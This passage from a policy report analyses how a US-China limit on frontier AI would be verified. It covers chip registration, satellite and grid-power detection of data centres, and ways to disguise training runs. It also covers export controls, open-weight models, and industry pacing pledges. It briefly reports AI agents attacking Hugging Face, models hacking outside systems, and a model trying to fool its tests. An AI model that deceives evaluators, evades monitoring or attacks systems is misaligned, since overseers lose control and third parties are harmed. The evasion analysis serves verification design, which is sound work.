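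Wagman's proposal removes the need for good faith, but it still depends indirectly on trust because it requires access to information inside AI companies. Outsiders may be able to detect a jump in compute from chip purchases or electricity use, but mainly people inside the company would see how much of the research AI performs or whether a model tries to fool its tests. Hostile governments are least willing to let such people report to a rival. Monitoring more signs would also produce more false alarms, each of which would give one side an excuse to accuse the other.

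None of the September texts goes this far. The closest is the Chinese plan to agree on what counts as a serious risk and a serious loss of control, because a warning sign is useless if the two governments define the danger differently. If work on those definitions has begun, it would matter more than another joint statement about human control.

Wagman's former field, anti-money laundering, has a form of outside enforcement that an AI agreement between the United States and China would probably also lack. Countries check each other's money-laundering laws through the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, and foreign banks are wary of doing business in countries on its blacklist. Governments do not have to trust one another for this to work. But the blacklist has mostly held weak or isolated states, such as North Korea and Iran, and no comparable group could easily punish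 the United States or China. Each would have to punish the other for cheating, most plausibly through tariffs or limits on access to technology. The trade officials who now run the AI dialogue do at least know how to use these measures.

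## Whether compliance could be checked as chip supply chains separate

An agreement without trust, like the one Wagman proposes, depends on checks that work against a government determined to cheat. To verify a limit on frontier training, somebody has to count the advanced chips, find the data centres, inspect them, and confirm what the chips computed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a cheat would attack whichever check is weakest. Even a perfect count of chips would therefore do little to verify the limit if nobody could tell what the chips were computing.

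### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart first exclude compute that could never support a large training run, such as personal computers. The rest is easiest to count at the factory, because so few companies can make the parts. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the specialised packaging. Three firms supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need in large amounts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that monitors at these sites could register every new AI chip and follow it to an approved data centre. If monitoring failed, governments could stop production altogether.

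Chips that companies sold before an agreement are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners have about 1.1 million of the rest, and small known companies own many of the others. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further tracing would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, many more than a secret frontier project would need.

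Timing a registered chip's replies can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most about 300 kilometres away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the software version of this check as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no new science. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. The method cannot find chips that their owners keep offline.

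### Finding the data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide because they have to get rid of so much heat. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual yardstick for AI compute, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

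Outsiders can learn a good deal about a data centre without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, visible cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Huawei was not trying to hide the site, however, so the estimate does not show whether the same methods would work on a concealed one.

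How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to exceed two proposed limits if their H100s ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed. The stricter limit, 10²⁴ operations, comes from Scher and colleagues, and the looser one, 10²⁷, comes from two other proposals.

| H100 chips at the site | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
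|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | Very large plant | 7 hours | 10 months |
| **10,000** | Unusual for the building's size | 3 days | 8 years |
| **1,000** | Similar to a hospital's or hotel's | 1 month | 80 years |
| **100** | Ordinary air-conditioning | 10 months | 800 years |

Satellites are useful for policing the looser limit, since a site that could break it within two years would need tens of thousands of chips, but they are nearly useless for the stricter limit, which a site the size of a shipping container could break in ten months. As algorithms improve and governments lower the limit to keep up, smaller sites begin to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that if a government actively hid its sites, outsiders could not rule out the existence of one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

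Developers can also split a training run among many small sites that exchange results over the internet. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way, but it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier.

Monitoring electricity use could help find small sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that a site with 16 H100s uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses have such steady demand. Of 796 sampled buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six did. A small site with its own meter would therefore stand out, but one sharing a meter with a large business would not, and inspectors would have to visit likely premises. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the United States would need about 30,000 visits a year, roughly as many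 as its workplace safety agency already makes. There is a precedent in British Columbia, where the power company compared readings across its network to find cannabis farms that were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were stealing power at the peak.

Parshall's method could help a government find small sites that private cheats run at home, but it is less useful for rivals checking each other. An American inspector in China would have to rely on data from Chinese state-owned grid companies, which the Chinese government could alter if it was cheating. For rivals, roughly 10,000 chips remains the better estimate of the smallest site they could detect.

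### Confirming what the chips computed

Inspectors could count chips and install cameras at declared sites today, but they could not tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one for customers (inference).

A data centre's electricity use could also reveal training. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that looks for this rhythm in readings from a meter outside the operator's control. It recognised undisguised training in at least 96 per cent of five-minute readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of readings from sites running inference. That would still mean about three false alarms a day at a data centre running only inference, so the team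 also tested judging sites on a full day's readings.

The best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found hid training in up to 73 per cent of short power readings. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with one false alarm per thousand runs. In small training experiments, the operator also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to get the same result when using the disguise. These findings are encouraging, but the power readings came from a simulation, not a real data centre. Other work with a similar rhythm of power use would also set off the detector.

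A developer that admits to a training run can prove in more detail what it did. It saves snapshots of the model during training and records which data it used between them. The verifier picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the computation and checks that it produces the next snapshot. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 5 per cent of them, repeating 60 would give the verifier about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, using 6 per cent of the original run's computation.

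Anyone who repeats the computation needs the model and its data, so this would have to be done on a separate group of computers that both governments trusted and from which neither could copy anything. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a review from the University of Oxford, describes a scheme that combines such a jointly verified data centre with purpose-built monitoring devices. It concludes that rules on AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years, with serious effort.

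An accurate record of one run does not rule out a second, secret run on the same chips, so the verifier has to compare all the declared work with what the chips could have done. On the assumptions in the table, 10,000 H100s perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. If the records are accurate to within 5 per cent, a cheat could hide 5 × 10²³ operations a month, which would break the stricter limit in two months but take more than a century to break the looser one. Scher and colleagues propose switching off the chips where checks leave this kind of doubt.

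Engineers are also working on ways to record the data that enters and leaves data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that would capture traffic on a data centre's external connection for later checks that both sides could trust. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network recording with repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. One rack is far smaller than a frontier data centre, but most of this work existed only on paper two years ago.

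The strongest checks would be built into the chips, which could count their own operations or certify what software they ran. Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Security features on AI chips, for instance, do not yet cover the large groups of chips used in training. Ansari cites an estimate that operation counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, the counters would become common between late 2031 and 2034.

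AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to code, messages and the logs of every job. This would let them check compliance with rules that can't be verified by metering power use, such as a limit on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. The article answers the objection that this would give away secrets by arguing that foreign spies can steal them anyway.

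A government that expects some theft still has reason not to make it easier, and Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that inspections which reveal too much can prevent a deal. Inspectors would also see only the companies they knew about, and Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute is probably outside the frontier laboratories. But the proposal is a serious option for an emergency, because two frightened governments could start such inspections quickly and replace them with less intrusive tools later.

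### What changes when China makes its own chips

If governments can register every new chip at the factory, a hidden data centre can hold only chips made before the agreement, which gradually become obsolete. A second supply chain outside the registration system would keep providing hidden data centres with new chips.

China's chip industry is still small. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, will make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that share could drop to around 1 per cent by 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei that year and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, giving it a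 roughly hundredfold lead in compute.

Market share is a poor guide to the effect on verification, though, because a treaty limit is a fixed quantity. On the assumptions in the table, the Horinger data centre, which runs on Huawei chips, could exceed even the looser limit in about a year. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

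Smuggling makes chips harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. The difference between the low and high estimates equals the compute of 16 data centres the size of Horinger. Trade records also disagree, with China recording $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 and Malaysia recording only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Owners of smuggled chips would also have a reason to keep them out of any later count, unless an agreement promised not to punish the owners.

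Verification would still be possible if China had a separate chip supply chain. Chip factories are enormous, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build one for frontier AI chips today. Inspectors would know which Chinese plants to watch, but they would need China to let them in. Outsiders could no longer estimate China's stock of chips from foreign companies' sales records, or cut off supplies if China cheated. Verification therefore depends more on China's consent as China makes more chips.

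With separate supply chains, neither government would trust monitoring features inside the other's chips, because a state could plant a hidden flaw during design or manufacture. External devices such as power meters and network recorders work on any company's chips, so they deserve a larger share of research money than they would with a single supply chain.

### Whether to withhold chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that withholding chips was one of the best ways to gain time to deal with AI's risks. He wanted to slow down but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with China. If China lacked the chips, the race would be between companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which he was confident could settle matters between themselves.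 He compared selling the chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing would profit, according to a World Economic Forum transcript.

There is some evidence that controls slow Chinese developers. Chan, the Brookings researcher, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese laboratories were short of compute, partly because of the controls, and that their best models trailed American ones by several months or more. But that is a small gap after more than three years of restrictions. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, cites Stanford University's finding that the leading American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. The controls may have kept China from catching up, but they have not provided the five to ten years that Amodei said he would like. Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers that the controls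 hold back.

According to Zanny Minton Beddoes, who chaired the Davos discussion, the Trump administration reasons that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years because the software for domestic ones is unstable and poorly documented. Legal sales also leave genuine records instead of the false ones left by smuggling.

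Maintaining that dependence through chip sales could greatly increase China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s, which are more advanced than Nvidia's H100s, in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Dependence gives Washington influence only if it is willing to stop the sales, and Beijing knows that. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply, so China has good reason to build its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia is allowed to sell there.

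Critics of strict controls worry that they speed up this effort and leave the world with a supply chain that no outsider can monitor. Ansari cites a game-theory model in which very strict controls push the rival to innovate faster, while very loose ones let evasion continue. A model cannot show how much of China's progress is due to the controls, because China has long sought self-sufficiency. According to Epoch AI's figures, the controls on chipmaking machines and memory are still keeping Chinese output low. The critics' argument is therefore more convincing about the 2030s, when the monitoring features built into chips might also finally be ready, than about today.

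Export controls on chipmaking machines and memory have a different effect from controls on finished chips, although these arguments often treat them as one policy. Controls on machines and memory keep production concentrated, which helps verification, while controls on finished chips encourage smuggling and create customers for Huawei. A government that cared most about verification might keep the restrictions on machines and sell some chips on condition that it could check where they were and how buyers used them. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that checks on the use of exported chips could replace bans on whole countries.

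China might refuse chips that an American agency could disable remotely, because they would give Washington power over much of China's economy. Other customers are worried too. Hajdari reports that in July 2026 the US secretary of state told American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" in US technology. A condition that allowed inspection but not shutdown would be easier to accept.

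### Models that anyone can download

Chip controls and data centre inspections do little about models whose weights are already public. The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models three to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Companies may also hold stronger models that they have not yet released, in which case open-weight models are further behind the frontier.

Suppose the open models were three months behind, the short end of that range, and the leading closed developers paused while the open developers did not. At an unchanged pace, the open models would catch up in three months. If progress slowed by half because the open developers no longer had a leader to copy, as in Gan's scenario, it would take six. Anyone could then download a system as capable as those the pause was meant to contain. The companies that had paused would be losing customers, and their governments their lead.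 The open models might already have caught up by the end of Finke's four months' notice of withdrawal.

An agreement among leading developers therefore has to include those that publish their models. Many of them are Chinese, so a bargain between Washington and Beijing could cover much of the field. But it would require a large concession from China, whose president urged other countries in July to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that open models are safer because outside researchers can examine them and find weaknesses. Such scrutiny is a real benefit, although Nvidia also gains when more people need chips to run models.

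Even a complete halt to new releases would leave existing models in circulation, and people can improve those. According to Ansari, adapting a model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is less than 10²³, the separate cap that Scher and colleagues set on further training of existing models. A cluster of 16 H100s could reach that cap in about six months, and their draft would not require anyone to register a cluster just below that size. No method of counting chips or watching data centres could reliably enforce the cap.

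If a closed model shows a dangerous ability first, the lag before open-weight models catch up gives governments and companies a few months to prepare, for instance by repairing the software flaws that the model can find. A slowdown that left out open-weight developers would shorten this lag, because they would keep advancing while closed developers slowed down.

### Safety research that rivals could share

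Much of the work on verification could begin before anyone agrees on a limit. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, looks for projects that the United States and China could share at low risk. It considers whether a project might expose secrets, help a rival, advance dangerous abilities generally, or give one side a chance to sabotage the other.

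Some safety research is risky for rivals to cooperate on. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it behave better but also makes it more useful, so sharing improvements to the method could help a competitor. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon requires knowledge that governments keep secret. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation.

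The two governments have a further reason to work together on verification, because neither would rely on a meter that the other had designed alone. As a modest first project, they could record the power use of real training runs at one site in each country and check whether the detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested on simulated data still works. Neither side would have to hand over a model or its training data. They could also build one of the small, jointly trusted computer clusters that Baker and colleagues list among what verification still lacks.

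American and Chinese AI safety researchers already work together, and China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for the Americans since 2017, when it overtook Britain. Even so, either side could sabotage any shared equipment by hiding a weakness in it. If the designs were published, as some engineers recommend for the processors that would guard AI chips, both governments could look for hidden flaws, but they would still have to check that the finished device matched the design.

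## AI companies' offers to slow down if others do

During 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and more than a thousand people who work at frontier laboratories called for ways to control the pace of AI development. Anthropic also said it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. Governments negotiating limits on AI would normally have to overcome resistance from their own industries, and these offers could remove that obstacle. How much the offers would help depends on their conditions, which news reports often left out.

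### Three requests that sound alike

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's in-house research organisation, published *When AI builds itself*, a paper on recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human help. The paper noted, as a sign that AI was already speeding up its own development, that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Scientific American reported doubts that this point was close.

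The Institute thought the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development. It expected Anthropic to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier did too, and if all of them could verify it. Heise online's *Skynet scenario* explains that less cautious developers could otherwise use a pause to catch up or get ahead. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the Institute promised to help build the systems that a credible slowdown would require and to organise a debate about verification. It did not promise that Anthropic would slow down or pause, even if other developers met the conditions.

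Much of the coverage presented Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down as a call to stop. According to the headline of Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), the company was urging a global pause. In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Chinese researchers likewise described Anthropic's paper as a call for the world's main labs to slow down or temporarily stop.

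In July Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that could coordinate a slowdown. Later that month, employees of frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The number of signatories later reached 1,171, up from the early count in Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). About a third were from OpenAI, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the pacing mechanisms before the government got involved.

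ABC30's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, reported that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. However, the staff did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The table separates what the main statements asked for.

| | Build the means to slow down | Slow down if others verifiably do | Slow down now |
|---|---|---|---|
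| **Anthropic Institute, June** | Yes | Anthropic expects that it would | No |
| **Staff statement, July** | Yes, with US government support | No promise | No |
| **Amodei's essay, September** | Yes, starting with outside evaluators | Yes, through agreements among companies and then governments | Yes, but Anthropic's only immediate step was to admit the evaluators |

A government could reasonably accept the first request and reject the third. The United States could fund better verification without losing any of its lead, whereas slowing down now might reduce that lead. Politicians who read all three requests as a demand to stop are likely to dismiss the first along with the third.

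### What Amodei proposed in September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) describes how his posts set off a public argument about slowing down. The first post had 172 million views. Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay.

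In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

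He also explained how researchers could use the extra time, which he thought earlier proposals for a pause had not done. He argued that models in 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about future dangers. Current models show what can go wrong. In his view, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

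The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

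Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make each model safe, not halting training. The evaluators would confirm that companies had taken that time.

His competitors' replies were unusually warm. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition rules before addressing safety, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report republished by ABC News. Anthropic's position in June was more conditional.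 However, nobody has specified how much the industry should slow down, which makes it easy to agree that it should.

### The condition about China

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement that both sides test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argued that each side would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to only somewhat fast, and compared the limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each country keep its deterrent, ABC News reported.

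The comparison leaves out how the superpowers checked those caps. Inspectors could count missiles, but checking a limit on the pace of AI development would probably require people inside the laboratories. Amodei's evaluators would do this in America, and China would have to admit similar evaluators.

Amodei proposes holding China back if it does not slow down too. In his essay, he urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote Chinese use of foreign data centres, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

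He needs something of this kind because American companies that slow down alone can gain only as much delay as their lead over China before China catches up. Suppose that lead is seven months, as Finke estimates, and both countries now advance at the same speed. If American companies slow to half speed and China does not, China draws level after 14 months. The Americans will have made seven months of progress in that time, a delay of seven months. A gentler slowdown would last longer but produce the same total delay.

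| American speed | Chinese speed | China draws level after | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 35 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 100% | 14 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 75% | 28 months | 14 months |
| 50% | 50% | Never | Keeps growing |

If only the United States slows down, it can therefore gain no more time than the length of its lead, which is less than the year or two Amodei wants. If export controls or anything else slowed China by a quarter, the delay would double. China might also slow without controls, as Gan's scenario assumes, because its developers partly copy the leaders. The calculation assumes that the United States would end its slowdown when China caught up.

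Keeping export controls also makes an agreement harder to reach, since China would probably want them lifted in return for accepting limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) still calls for the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". That would strengthen any Chinese suspicion that the limits were meant to keep China behind, as the Soviet Union suspected of the Baruch Plan.

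The Anthropic CEO's essay calling for an AI slowdown warned that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Two days later, China's foreign ministry dismissed the warning as fearmongering, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry also criticised the essay. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, focused on the proposed restrictions and gave much less attention to the slowdown.

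These replies are poor evidence of what Beijing would accept from Washington. They were a response to an American businessman who had asked for sanctions on China's industry, and the two governments agreed to start their AI dialogue only ten days later.

Bauschard (2026), an American, agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, and how large and lasting it would have to be before it became military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. The size of the feared loss matters because, if a short Chinese lead would do limited harm, American companies could slow down for longer without an agreement.

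### Whether companies need anyone's permission

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, objects that companies are already free to slow down. He is partly right. OpenAI said in August that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, though no treaty required it to. Any company could also hold back a model, give evaluators access or use more of its computing power for safety work.

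The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and investors, while the danger continues elsewhere. The staff statement makes this argument for countries as well as companies. The companies also want to slow down jointly, which they are not clearly free to do. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Sacks's point is therefore a much stronger objection to a company that says it cannot slow down at all than to one that asks permission to slow down jointly.

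A related criticism is that a worldwide condition can never be met, so a promise that depends on it commits a company to nothing. Each extra party does make the condition harder to meet. If six developers each had an 80 per cent chance of verifiably slowing down, independently of one another, the chance that all six would do so would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. For three developers it would be 51 per cent. In practice the decisions would not be independent, since each company would be more willing to slow down once it saw the others doing so, which could raise the odds considerably.

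Anthropic's June condition is narrower than critics suggest. It covers the few developers at or near the frontier and leaves out most countries and companies. Amodei's September plan also partly answers the criticism, because its first step needs nobody's agreement and its second doesn't need China's. The criticism applies most strongly to a complete pause, which does depend on everyone near the frontier. A company that meant the offer seriously would spend heavily on the verification that could make it binding, and that spending would be better evidence of its intent than more essays.

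### Money and motive

Anthropic had much to gain from attention when it made its June offer. It had reportedly filed confidentially for a share sale days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion, and Fudan University researchers questioned the timing. In September the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees with him that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom. But it argues that Anthropic was ahead commercially, with two profitable quarters in a row, and that a general slowdown would tend to keep it there. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also disputes the comparison between outside evaluators and the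 supervisors who sit inside banks. Those supervisors have influence because governments can punish a bank that ignores them, while an evaluator who can only write a report has to rely on embarrassing the company.

Amodei's commercial interest does not make his argument wrong, but it differs across the parts of his plan. Evaluators burden Anthropic first. A limit on AI doing AI research would probably hurt the companies that have automated the most, which may include Anthropic. The chip restrictions hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Because that part of the plan best matches his interests, it is the part for which readers have most reason to look for independent evidence.

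Amodei has also asked for rules with penalties. In a June essay, he proposed requiring frontier models to pass technical tests, as aircraft do for the Federal Aviation Administration. After the September essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would let the government block unsafe models. Such a law would answer much of Karpf's objection about evaluators, if Congress passed it.

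### Resistance in Washington

The Trump administration has been the most important obstacle on the American side, since it could give companies legal cover to coordinate and could take their offer to China. In May Trump called off a signing event for an order on government review of new models because he disliked the text. According to Fortune (2026), he said, "We’re leading China, we’re leading everybody," and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before its release. After objections from industry and Sacks, the order Trump signed in June allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land, and the review remained voluntary.

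Trump responded to the September essay with a burst of social media posts about winning the race. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with him. The objection that slowing down would help China is strong against an American pause but weaker against pacing, which Amodei designed to keep the United States ahead.

On 29 September, five days after Xi's visit to Washington, Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia to the White House to sign a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. None of the terms reported at the time limits how fast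 anyone may develop AI.

Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu (2026) interpreted as declaring the job done in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord spread Amodei's first step to several competitors within three weeks, faster than most regulation. It also gave the administration a reason to say the second step was unnecessary.

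### What the companies have done since

Anthropic has kept its one unconditional promise and begun working with embedded evaluators. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", a step Karpf had faulted Anthropic for not taking. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

Other events point away from a slowdown. On the day of the White House signing, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent in everyday life. *The New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu noted that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

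In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had coined the term "pacing". In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. Their account is one side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. If they are right, this fear matters for any slowdown, because evaluators inside a company learn much from staff who are willing to talk. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, when it investigated the Hugging Face incident.

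In his November essay, Amodei moved from voluntary steps towards legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier. Under his proposal, states could go further than the federal rules, and companies would stay liable for harm they caused through carelessness. He also supported three bills on chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, backs most of these measures but attacks the strategy behind them. Anthropic tries to lead in capability so that others will copy its safety practices, and he argues that this draws competitors into racing towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate for such systems.

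Frontier development has not slowed. Companies have held back particular models, but no group of them has announced a shared pace of development, and Amodei wrote in November that "everything is happening faster". In the same essay he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December he said he would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. He can hold both positions because he does not expect anyone to meet that condition soon.

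## Whether declining cooperation is a reason to build advanced AI sooner or later

In 2019 Eli Tyre asked on an online forum whether it would get easier or harder over time for the world to agree not to build AGI. Tyre imagined several teams being able to build it but all holding back until they knew how to control it. The verifiable global freeze that Amodei says he would support is an agreement of this kind. If such agreements become less likely every year, someone could argue that the careful course is to build AGI soon, while some cooperation remains. If they become more likely, or if safety research improves fast enough, the careful course is to wait.

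### What has changed since 2019

Tyre and the people who replied listed several ways time might help or hurt. Most of these factors have since moved in the direction they expected.

| Factor | Expected effect on agreement | Change since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of computing** | Harder, as more groups can afford to build AGI | Older abilities are cheap to copy, but the frontier still takes thousands of expensive chips |
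| **Number of developers** | Harder, as one clear favourite becomes many | At least five large American companies and several Chinese ones |
| **Visible rewards** | Harder, as governments and investors see what AI can do | Anthropic alone has been valued near $1 trillion |
| **Belief in the danger** | Easier, as more people accept it | Company heads, Britain's prime minister and a Chinese party journal have warned of losing control |
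| **Protection against theft** | Easier, if developers can pause without being robbed | Still weak in 2025 |
| **Monitoring** | Easier, as checking improves | Several promising methods, mostly untested at full scale |

A company gains little by holding back a model that a rival can steal. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage reported that independent experts thought frontier companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers.

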